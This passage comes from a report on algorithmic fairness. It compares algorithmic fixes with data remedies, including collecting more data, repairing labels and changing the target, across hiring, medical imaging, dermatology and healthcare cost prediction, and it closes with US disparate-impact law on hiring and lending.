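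The college could collect better records on its students without the vendor's help, but only the vendor could use them to improve the model. McConvey and colleagues had no figures from the real system, such as its flag rates, to compare with the replica's. Their percentages therefore illustrate what can go wrong and don't describe the product the college bought.

### Hiring models adjusted by the vendor

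A vendor can adjust its models before selling them, but customers may use them in ways that hide any remaining gap between groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million job applications that went through pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then determined which applicants to recommend.

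Pymetrics says that it tries to remove bias from every model. An earlier study, which it funded, inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid *adverse impact*, which is a form of in-processing. The outside evidence doesn't cover the company's other models.

US regulators look for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule. They divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. This is a looser version of demographic parity. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest ratio was 0.90, so the models appeared to pass easily.

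But people apply for particular jobs, and US guidelines apply the rule to each job. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, they found adverse impact that the pooled figures had hidden:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if selection rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

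Pooling hides these gaps because differences in opposite directions cancel out. If one job has selection rates of 60 per cent for group 1 and 40 per cent for group 2, and another of equal size has the reverse, both jobs fail the rule even though the pooled rates are identical.

Chance doesn't explain the result. With hundreds of positions, some would fail by luck, so the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Without that correction, 17.6 per cent of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. The main uncertainty is that only about 40 per cent of applicants reported their race. The researchers think they undercounted adverse impact, because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had done so.

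Nobody has shown why the gaps remained. A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on the people who later apply for a particular job, as happened in Amsterdam. The constraint may also have narrowed the gaps without closing them. Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they had no unconstrained versions of the models to compare. They also had no data on how well applicants would have done the job, so they could measure differences in selection but not in accuracy.

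Checking each job separately does not show whether the same person is being rejected for several. An applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days, and different employers' models use them in similar ways. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any of them, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation of people applying more widely, applicants needed to try 25 models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Equal selection rates for each group would not prevent the same person from being rejected repeatedly.

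The choice between pooled and separate figures also affects legal audits. New York City requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited for bias, and its official guidance describes an audit that pools a vendor's data from several employers. A vendor's models could pass that audit even if many of the jobs they screen for would fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors check each position separately.

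## Studies that changed the data instead

Gathering more cases, correcting labels or changing what a model predicts can add information that the image distortions in NH-Fair and the new weights in Amsterdam could not. These data remedies should be judged by the same standards as the algorithmic fixes, including whether any group ended up worse off and whether something simpler would have worked as well.

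### More women in the training data

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of changing only the proportion of women in the training data. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 diseases, and trained the same network on sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the images showed women. The sets were all the same size, and the men's and women's images included equal numbers of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

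Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women did, and the reverse held for men. When one sex made up a quarter of the training set, average performance for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. But a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set made up entirely of that sex.

That last result is encouraging because replacing half the women in an all-female training set with men did not measurably worsen results for women. Balancing a badly skewed dataset can therefore help the smaller group with little or no harm to the larger one, which few of the algorithmic fixes achieved on images. The pattern also held for two other network designs and for the CheXpert dataset.

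Balancing the real NIH collection by sex would probably bring only a small gain, since 43.5 per cent of its images already show women. Racial imbalance is often much more severe. In CheXpert, for example, 7 per cent of the training scans came from Black patients.

Balancing the training data also left some gaps open. The gap for collapsed lung remained even after training only on women, and Petersen and colleagues (2023) report the same for pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lungs). Both gaps were larger with a balanced set than with a women-only set. No disease clearly showed the opposite pattern.

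Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, cropped out the lower two fifths of every X-ray, leaving only the area above the breasts, to test whether breast tissue caused the performance gap between the sexes. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained.

Two other results suggest that anatomy is not the main cause. For collapsed lung, networks did better on men in the NIH data whatever the mix of men and women in the training set, but better on women in CheXpert. When Weng and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only on NIH test scans, regardless of where the training scans came from. The gap seems to come from something in the NIH scans or their labels, and adding women to the training set can't correct a problem in the test data.

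Chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, may be part of the problem. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks did worse on patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain, or a drain but no collapsed lung. A network that relies on drains is least useful for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. More scans of treated women would only reinforce that reliance. Scans taken before treatment would help more, and so would labels that record which patients have drains, because developers could use them to balance the data.

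### Brain scans, where more women helped men too

Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, ran a similar experiment with brain scans. They trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using 379 scans for each network and varying the share of women from 0 to 100 per cent. As the share of women rose, performance improved slightly for both sexes, even though the training data included fewer men.

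The evidence is modest. Only three of the trends were statistically significant, and all three came from predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's, a harder task that the networks had not trained on. The researchers suspect that women's scans made better training examples because the disease progresses differently in women, but they didn't test this.

They also fitted a much simpler model, a logistic regression that used only age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of two brain regions that shrink in Alzheimer's. It performed significantly better than the network, and the share of women in the training data did not significantly affect it. A network trained on a few hundred scans has to learn from those patients which features matter, whereas the simpler model started with measurements doctors already knew were relevant. The simpler model also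 benefited from outside data, because the software that measured the brain regions relied on maps built from other people's scans.

For a small dataset, choosing better measurements may make a model less sensitive to who is in the data than changing which people are included would.

### Photographs of darker skin

Models that detect skin cancer tend to do worse on darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found an average AUROC difference of 0.07.

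In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection of 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a diagnosis from a biopsy. It includes 208 images of light skin (types I–II on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use) and 207 of dark skin (types V–VI).

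They then tested existing models on telling malignant lesions from benign ones. For two of the models they could also *fine-tune* the network, which means continuing its training on new examples. For one of these, DeepDerm, they tried three algorithmic fixes on the original training data as well. The results, as AUROC, were:

| Model | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm, original | 0.61 | 0.50 |
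| DeepDerm with GroupDRO | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| DeepDerm with CORAL (aligns groups' representations) | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DeepDerm with CDANN (adversary) | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| DeepDerm, fine-tuned on DDI | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000, original | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| HAM 10000, fine-tuned on DDI | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The original DeepDerm had an AUROC of 0.50 on dark skin, which is no better than chance, so no threshold could have made it useful on those images. Equalized odds would have required chance-level performance on light skin too. Fine-tuning on only about 390 images closed the gap by improving results for both groups.

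This is one of the few experiments that compared new data with algorithmic fixes on the same task, but the algorithmic fixes were at a disadvantage. The old training data had no record of skin tone, and the patients were predominantly White. Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021) explain in an earlier version of the work, *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, that they had to group images by source and diagnosis instead, in the hope that skin tone varied between sources. The result therefore shows that these methods can't make up for missing examples, but not how they would perform with a reasonable number of images of dark skin and correct group labels.

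The fine-tuned models had another advantage, because their test images came from the same collection as their new training images. They could learn what images from Stanford's phone cameras look like and which kinds of lesion its doctors choose to biopsy. Each test set included only about ten cancers on dark skin, although the researchers averaged the results over 20 random splits. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) also found that fine-tuning narrowed the gap, but it used images from the same collection, so it can't show that the improvement would carry over to another hospital.

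### Skin tone or disease?

The gap in DDI may not be entirely due to skin tone. Daneshjou and colleagues tried to match each lesion on dark skin with one of the same diagnosis on light skin, but could not always find one. They classed 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as uncommon diseases, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. The models had trained mostly on common cancers.

When the researchers tested only common diseases, the gap disappeared for ModelDerm, a third model that they could not fine-tune because they could use it only through an online service. Its AUROC was 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin. DeepDerm and HAM 10000 still had gaps of 0.09 and 0.13, but these figures are very uncertain because only 16 cancers on dark skin remained in the test.

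*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found only a small effect of skin tone on the same images, and examines whether differences in the mix of diseases matter more when a model moves to a new clinic. The answer affects which images to collect, because if the models mainly lacked examples of rare cancers, hundreds of photographs of common moles on dark skin would help little. Fine-tuning on DDI supplied both rare diseases and dark skin, so it can't show which the models needed.

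The biopsies matter as well, because many skin datasets get their labels from dermatologists who look only at a photograph. When three dermatologists labelled the DDI images this way, their majority vote identified 84 per cent of the cancers on light skin but only 40 per cent of those on dark skin. Adding more photographs labelled this way would train a model to repeat the dermatologists' mistakes.

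### Predicting need instead of cost

In the best-known example of a data remedy, the problem was the outcome the model predicted. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

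*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) cites the study's estimate that choosing patients by need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The estimate comes from a simulation, not from a retrained model in use. The simulation replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the cut-off were equally ill. The figure shows the size of the disparity, and a model trained on a better measure of need might remove only part of it.

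The algorithm did not have a group performance gap in the usual sense. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, note that models predict costs about equally well for Black and White patients. A developer who checked error rates against the cost records would have found little to fix. More data on Black patients would not have helped, because the model would have predicted more precisely how little the health system spent on them.

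Changing the outcome a model predicts can also take little effort. The insurance records already listed patients' chronic conditions, so a developer could train a model to predict the number of active conditions without recruiting anyone. That count is still an imperfect measure of need because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If doctors miss more disease in one group, the new model will also underestimate that group's needs, though probably by less than a model that predicts spending.

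### Working out what to collect

More data, better labels and a new target solve different problems, and a developer who picks the wrong one may spend a lot for nothing. Gulamali and colleagues designed a measure called AEquity to help with the choice before large-scale collection begins. It works as follows:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group. For chest X-rays, they used 1,024 scans.
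2. Train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on increasing amounts of data. Do this for each group separately and for both together.
3. Plot the reconstruction error against the number of examples, and use the shape of the curve to estimate how many examples the network needs.
4. Express that number as a power of two. A difference of 1 between groups then means that one needs twice as many examples as the other.

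The recommendation depends on how the values compare:

| Pattern | Likely problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The groups' values differ much more for one outcome than for another | The first outcome means different things in the two groups | Predict the outcome with the smaller difference |
| Combining the groups doesn't raise the value | One group has too few examples | Collect equally from both groups |
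| Combining the groups raises the value | One group's data are more varied | Collect mainly from the disadvantaged group |

On the healthcare cost data, the method correctly identified total cost as the biased outcome. Among high-risk patients, the values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 when the outcome was total cost, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples. When the outcome was the number of chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The method needed only 3 per cent of the data, though the researchers already knew which outcome was biased.

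### Guided collection against an algorithmic baseline

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 compare new data with an algorithmic fix on the same task. Gulamali and colleagues come close with their X-ray experiment, but they gathered no new scans. They imitated collection by choosing up to 30,000 scans from an existing dataset, following AEquity's recommendation for each diagnosis. With an older type of network, the AUROC changed as follows for five of the nine findings:

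| Finding | White patients, before | White patients, after | Black patients, before | Black patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Atelectasis (airless lung tissue) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Consolidation (fluid-filled lung tissue) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Gulamali and colleagues report that the gap between Black and White patients shrank by 29 to 96.5 per cent, depending on the finding. For edema and atelectasis, results improved for both groups. For pneumonia, the gap shrank because results got worse for White patients, and for consolidation they got worse for everyone. Changing the data, like adding a fairness penalty, can therefore narrow a gap by making results worse, and in either case the percentage reduction alone doesn't show whether this happened.

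The researchers also compared guided collection with balanced ERM on a newer network, a vision transformer. No algorithmic method had beaten balanced ERM in the earlier chest X-ray study. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended leaving the mix of patients as it was. Gulamali and colleagues conclude that guided collection outperformed balanced ERM for the other five, but its AUROC for Black patients was higher for only two of them and lower for three. The clearest gain was for pneumonia, from 0.771 to 0.784, and the clearest loss was for atelectasis, from 0.846 to 0.840. For collapsed lung, which had the largest gap, the difference between Black and White patients stayed at about 0.07 with either method.

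Changing the network made a much bigger difference than changing the data. With no adjustment to the mix of patients, the AUROC for effusions in Black patients was 0.64 with the older network and 0.92 with the newer one. On all nine findings, switching to the newer network improved performance for Black patients more than guided collection had. But it didn't close every gap, and the gap for collapsed lung grew from 0.05 to 0.07.

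In a third test, Gulamali and colleagues predicted deaths among 47,261 people in a US health survey. Guided collection reduced the gap in AUROC between Black and White people by up to 80 per cent, and did better than balanced ERM and recalibrating the model's scores. But the researchers had also changed the outcome from death within one year to death within five, so not all of the improvement came from collecting data from different people.

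The published values don't clearly support the choice of whose data to collect, either. AEquity gives higher values to groups that need more data. The value was 7.0 for White people and 6.6 for Black people, yet the researchers prioritised data from Black people. The results may still be useful, but they are weak evidence that developers can use the measure itself to decide which groups need more data.

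### Résumés that only looked fair

New data can also show that an apparent success was not real. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Illusion of Fairness* with data from an earlier *audit study*, a type of experiment in which researchers send out fictitious applications that are comparable except for one characteristic. To measure age discrimination, the researchers in that study had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 US job openings. Employers called back 19 per cent of the applicants aged about 30, but 14 per cent of those aged about 50 or 65.

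Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, as a firm might to automate its screening. They first tried a common form of pre-processing, randomly deleting rejected older applicants until both age groups had the same callback rate in the training data. Each model then selected the top 16 per cent of applicants, and the researchers compared the two age groups' false positive rates.

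Measured against the employers' original decisions, the resampled random forest slightly favoured older applicants, with a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points higher for them than for younger ones. But those decisions were discriminatory. Some younger applicants got a callback only because of their age, and those callbacks are still marked as correct in the original labels. Deleting rejected older applicants evens out the totals but doesn't correct any individual decision.

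The audit study made a correction possible. Because the résumés were comparable by design, the two age groups should have had equal callback rates. Sariola and colleagues repaired the labels in three steps:

1. Train a random forest to estimate each applicant's chance of a callback, once as a younger applicant and once as an older one. The difference is the estimated effect of age.
2. Use these estimates to change one younger applicant's callback to a rejection and one older applicant's rejection to a callback.
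3. Repeat until the callback rates are equal.

Measured against the repaired labels, the resampled random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points and a resampled neural network by 9.5 points. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's disparity to 1.7 points and lowered its AUROC by about 0.01.

This comparison gives label repair an advantage, because the same procedure produced both the training and test labels. The audit design shows that overall callback rates should be equal, but not which individual decisions were discriminatory, so the repaired labels are partly guesswork. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with AUROCs just under 0.6. The warning about resampling is better supported than the exact size of the improvement.

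An ordinary hiring dataset could be even more misleading, because applicants' skills often differ by age. Sariola and colleagues simulated this by selecting résumés so that 90 per cent of younger applicants and 10 per cent of older ones spoke Spanish, which employers valued. After resampling, the neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points, but it favoured younger ones by 27 points when measured against the repaired labels.

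### What new data cost

An audit study on this scale takes a lot of work and takes up the time of thousands of employers who don't know the applicants are fictitious. Medical data can be even harder to get. Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante (2022), in *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, list the main obstacles: patients have to consent to the use of their data, specialists have to examine and label each case, and some conditions are so rare that a hospital may not see enough of them.

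DDI shows how slow collecting images can be. Daneshjou and colleagues searched ten years of records at a large academic hospital and found 48 images of cancers on dark skin. Dermatologists also had to confirm skin tones, check diagnoses against the biopsy reports, grade the photographs, and make sure that nobody was identifiable. The collection still isn't typical of the lesions people worry about, because doctors rarely biopsy those that look harmless.

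Pooling data from several hospitals would be faster, but it makes privacy harder to protect. Developers need patients' race, sex and age to measure gaps between groups, but Ricci Lara and colleagues point out that publishing these details can conflict with privacy. Many public imaging datasets omit some of these details. Most of the datasets also come from Europe and North America, so a hospital in Latin America or Africa may find few with patients like its own.

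Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that members of a group targeted for data collection may have reason to distrust medical research, and suggest that measuring a gap openly could help build trust. Artificial images would avoid the need to recruit anyone, but the researchers warn that models can deteriorate when they train repeatedly on other models' output, and don't regard such images as a full substitute for images of real patients.

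## Choosing between an algorithmic and a data remedy

New data can take years to collect, so it helps to find out why a gap between groups exists before deciding how to close it. More scans will do little if the labels are faulty, and a different threshold may be enough if the model already ranks cases equally well in both groups.

### Finding the cause

In their 2023 paper on medical machine learning, Petersen and colleagues match the likely causes of a gap with ways to detect them and ways to fix them. In simplified form, their scheme is:

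| Cause of the gap | How it shows | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or biased labels, or an unrepresentative sample | Experts who recheck the labels disagree with them, or the labels conflict with other measures of health | Better labels, a different outcome to predict, or training methods that allow for label errors |
| Groups that need different predictions from the same inputs | Results change when the developer balances the groups or trains a model for each | A separate model for each group, or extra inputs that explain the difference |
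| Too simple a model | A more flexible model, or balancing the groups, helps the worse-off group | A more flexible model |
| Too few examples for a flexible model | The group's error is still falling as the developer adds examples | More examples from that group, a simpler model or stronger regularisation |
| An intrinsically harder task | The group's error levels off at a higher value | New measurements, or a different task or target population |

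Checking the labels comes first because the other checks compare predictions with them. Petersen and colleagues think this will almost always require medical experts, since the records alone can't show whether one group has less disease or doctors just diagnose it less often in that group.

Another early check is whether a gap between two groups comes from some other difference between them, such as age. If a model does badly on elderly patients, and the women in the test data are older than the men, the model will look biased against women. Comparing men and women of the same age would reveal the mistake.

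Groups need different predictions when the same inputs mean different things for them. Suppose a certain level of a blood marker indicates disease in men but is normal in women. A model that doesn't know the patient's sex will misclassify either men or women with that level. Training a separate model for each sex would solve this, but each model would learn from fewer people. Chen and colleagues tried separate models in preliminary tests and found that error rose in both groups.

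A task can be harder in one group because the inputs are less clear or lack important information. For example, ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be lower in quality. Hormone levels affect many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women, so a model without hormone measurements may do worse on women no matter how many women are in its training data.

A group's size is a poor guide to which cause applies. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups, though they made up only 3.4 per cent of the data and White patients made up 71 per cent.

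The scheme's remedies include neither group thresholds nor fairness penalties, partly because Petersen and colleagues consider only overall performance, such as accuracy or AUROC, and leave out gaps that appear only in true or false positive rates. They also warn that none of the checks is guaranteed to find the cause.

### Learning curves by group

A shortage of examples and a harder task can produce the same gap, but more data of the same kind will help only with a shortage. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues plot a *learning curve* for each group, which shows how its error falls as the training data grow. They assume that, beyond some minimum amount of data, the curve has this shape:

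error in group a = αₐ × nₐ^(−βₐ) + δₐ

Here nₐ is the number of training examples from group a. The first term is the excess error due to limited data, and βₐ sets how quickly it shrinks. The second term, δₐ, is the floor that the error approaches with unlimited data of the same kind. A developer can estimate the curve from data already in hand:

1. Set aside part of the data for testing. Chen and colleagues used at least 20 per cent.
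2. Train the model on random subsets of different sizes and record each group's error on the test data.
3. Repeat with new random splits, 50 times in their experiments, and average the results.
4. Fit the formula to each group's averages and extend the curve to larger amounts of data.

On the Adult income dataset, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40 per cent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. A developer who had imposed a fairness constraint at 1,000 people would have given up accuracy to close a gap that more data would have partly closed.

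More of the same records would not have removed either gap, though. With the full dataset, the false negative rates differed by 6 percentage points and the false positive rates by 8. The fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would reduce the first difference to about 4 points and leave the second at about 8. More data looked much more useful for a model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. Its average squared error was 0.36 for books by women and 0.22 for books by men, and Chen and colleagues estimate that more reviews of books by the less represented sex might remove the gap.

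### A worked example

Suppose that a model's error in group B is 26 per cent with 2,500 examples from that group and 23 per cent with 10,000. Assume also that the excess error falls with the square root of the sample size, so that β is ½. Then:

26 = δ + α/√2,500 = δ + α/50

23 = δ + α/√10,000 = δ + α/100

Subtracting gives α/100 = 3, so α is 300 and the floor δ is 20 per cent. With 40,000 examples, the error would be 20 + 300/200, or 21.5 per cent.

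Group A has an error of 15.5 per cent and a floor of 15. The gap of 7.5 points therefore has two parts:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error from limited data | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Floor | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Total error | 15.5 | 23.0 | 7.5 |

The developer could respond in several ways:

| Response | Errors per 100 people, group A | Errors per 100 people, group B |
|---|---|---|
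| Do nothing | 15.5 | 23.0 |
| Collect 30,000 more examples from group B | 15.5 | 21.5 |
| Collect 150,000 more examples from group B | 15.5 | 20.8 |
| Worsen group A until the errors match | 23.0 | 23.0 |

Worsening group A's predictions closes the gap completely, but it adds 7.5 errors per hundred people in A and prevents none in B. Collecting more of the same data reduces B's error rate, but never below 20 per cent, and halving the error above that level takes four times as many examples. To close the remaining 5-point gap without hurting A, the developer has to find out why B's error rate stops falling at 20 per cent.

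The answer also depends heavily on the assumption about the square root. Two measurements can't determine all three numbers in the formula, and other values of β fit them equally well:

| Value of β in group B | Floor for B | B's error with 40,000 examples | Part of the gap due to limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.7 points |
| ½ | 20.0% | 21.5% | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 22.0% | 22.3% | 0.5 points |

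Nearly the whole gap comes from limited data if β is ¼, but hardly any of it does if β is 1. Chen and colleagues warn that floors are hard to estimate because the excess error tends to dominate the curve at realistic sample sizes. The forecasts for 40,000 examples differ much less than the floors, so a learning curve is more useful for deciding whether to buy the next batch of data than for estimating what unlimited data would achieve.

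Training on smaller subsets can help a developer choose between these values without collecting more data. With only 625 examples from group B, the three curves predict errors of 30, 32 and 38 per cent, which the developer could probably tell apart. But the formula describes large samples and may not hold for very small ones.

### What can hide behind a floor

The floor combines irreducible error with any estimator bias that would remain with unlimited data, so a higher floor doesn't prove that a group is harder to predict. If the model is too simple to fit group B, its error on that group will level off too early. The developer can check for this by redrawing the curve with a more flexible model. In Gulamali and colleagues' X-ray experiment, for instance, a newer network was far better than an older one at detecting effusions in Black patients with the same mix of training data, so the older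 network's results were not the limit of what X-rays can show.

Methods for estimating the irreducible error directly can disagree widely. When Chen and colleagues tried three on the Adult data, one gave a range of 0.1 to 4 per cent for the lowest achievable error for men, and another gave 10 to 19 per cent. All three gave a higher upper limit for men than for women, so the direction of the difference may be right even though its size is highly uncertain.

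Bad labels can also raise a floor. Suppose that the model's true error in group B is 15 per cent, as in group A, but that 7 per cent of B's test labels are wrong at random. The model will then disagree with the labels in two cases: when it is wrong and the label is right, and when it is right and the label is wrong. The measured error is:

0.15 × 0.93 + 0.85 × 0.07 = 0.20

That is enough to produce the whole 5-point difference in floors, even if the model were equally good in both groups. Rechecking a few hundred labels could therefore save a developer from buying tens of thousands of examples, or from making group A's predictions worse to close a gap that doesn't exist.

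If the labels are sound and better models don't help, the next step is to look for missing information. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for the kinds of people with the widest gap. In the Adult data, the model missed 41 per cent of high earners among women in managerial jobs but only 16 per cent among men in such jobs. In other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54 per cent for women and 46 per cent for men. "Manager" may be too broad a category to predict women's pay, in which case a more detailed job description would help more than additional records. In medicine, where an extra test can be expensive, Petersen and colleagues point to methods for choosing which patients would benefit from it.

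Chen and colleagues think that trading accuracy for equality makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more. They also consider it unethical to randomise predictions in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. These objections apply strongly to fixes that make predictions worse, but much less to lowering one group's threshold, which can help the hospital find disease it would otherwise miss.

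### When a threshold is the right tool

The case for changing the threshold is clearest when the model ranks people equally well in each group but flags the groups differently. The effusion model, which had equal AUROCs, is an example. More scans of Black patients might have improved the ranking, but there is no reason to think they would have corrected the threshold.

The harm done by a false alarm matters too. In that example, lowering the threshold caught 54 more effusions but caused 111 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if missing an effusion does more than about twice the harm of a false alarm. That seems likely if a false alarm means a radiologist spends another minute on a scan, but less likely if it leads to surgery.

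Adjusting thresholds is also useful when the data remedy is years away. Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, argue that policymakers otherwise have to choose between releasing a tool that works worse for some groups and withholding it from people it could help. Some bioethicists have proposed using such tools only for the groups they serve well, which leaves everyone else with older methods. Abdulrahman and Trengove, who work at the drug company GSK, would instead adjust the threshold for the underserved group.

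Their main evidence comes from a test that doesn't use AI. In bowel cancer screening, a laboratory measures the blood in a stool sample, and people above a threshold concentration usually have a colonoscopy. Women tend to have less blood in their samples, so at any threshold the test finds a smaller share of cancers in women than in men. England used a threshold of 120 micrograms per gram for everyone when the paper appeared. Sweden used 40 for women and 80 for men, which made detection rates more equal but also led to more colonoscopies that found nothing.

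Abdulrahman and Trengove recommend adjusting a threshold only under certain conditions:

- An analysis by group has shown that the tool misses more disease in one of them.
- The follow-up test is low-risk and the benefit of finding disease is high. They cite a trial in which about 12,000 people had a colonoscopy and none died or suffered a perforated bowel within 30 days.
- A person checks the result before anything serious happens. In England, a specialist nurse first assesses whether the patient is fit for a colonoscopy.
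- The health service has the staff and equipment for the extra tests.
- Someone keeps checking the threshold after deployment, because patterns of disease change.

They reject the cheaper option of raising the threshold for men, which would equalise detection by missing more of men's cancers.

The conditions are sensible, but the economic argument is thin. Abdulrahman and Trengove say they weigh costs and benefits, but they never total either. They also don't consider lowering the threshold for everyone by a smaller amount. If a clinic can afford 1,000 more colonoscopies, giving them all to women may equalise detection, but giving some to men with borderline results might find more cancers. The paper cites a Swedish study as finding that nearly 25 per cent of women who would have tested negative under a universal threshold had cancer. That is implausibly high. The study probably found that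 about a quarter of the women with detected cancers would have tested negative under that threshold.

The step from stool tests to AI is also weaker than it looks. Their AI example is a commercial model for reading mammograms, which raises more false alarms for Black women. They suggest this could be a form of levelling up if the model had previously missed more of these women's cancers, but they offer no evidence that it had. Without such evidence, the extra false alarms are just errors, and in a national programme that requires two readings of each mammogram, a human reader could at least catch many of them.

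### Hiring and lending law in the United States

A threshold that makes sense medically may be illegal elsewhere, and US hiring is the clearest example. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat people differently because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which lawyers call *disparate treatment*. Since 1991 it has also banned employers from using different cutoff scores for these groups on employment-related tests, or otherwise altering the results by group. The law doesn't mention algorithms, but a model that scores applicants looks very much like a test, and a separate threshold for each race is a different cutoff score.

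Title VII also covers *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral practice, such as an exam, harms one group more than others. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, it can lose if it refuses to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact. An employer may therefore need to look for a fairer model, but it can't create one by adjusting applicants' scores based on race.

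In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court limited what employers can do to avoid disparate impact. The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better than others. The court ruled that an employer can take a race-based step like this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and found that New Haven had no such basis.

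The legal position of in-processing is less clear. A fairness-trained model can apply the same rule and cutoff to every applicant without knowing anyone's race, but the developer has still used race to shape the rule. The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the US government, argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That reasoning could cover a training penalty on the gap in selection rates between racial groups, though the opinion doesn't discuss fairness algorithms.

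The opinion binds federal agencies but isn't a court ruling, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026). The text of Title VII hasn't changed, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact cases. But federal agencies are pulling back from disparate-impact enforcement. On 30 June, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, rescinded two documents that were almost 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

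Lending rules have moved in the same direction. A federal rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from the regulation on equal credit, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It also restricts special credit programmes that select customers by characteristics such as race or sex, as Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes. US lenders now have less legal reason to look for gaps between groups and less freedom to correct them by treating groups differently.

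These changes strengthen the case for data remedies in the United States. An employer that improves its performance records, or adds a more informative work sample for every applicant, does not adjust anyone's score because of race and can justify the change on accuracy alone. The legal risk is probably lower than with a threshold or a fairness constraint, although an employer that chose new data purely to alter the racial balance might still face a challenge under the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning.

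### Sensitive data in the European Union

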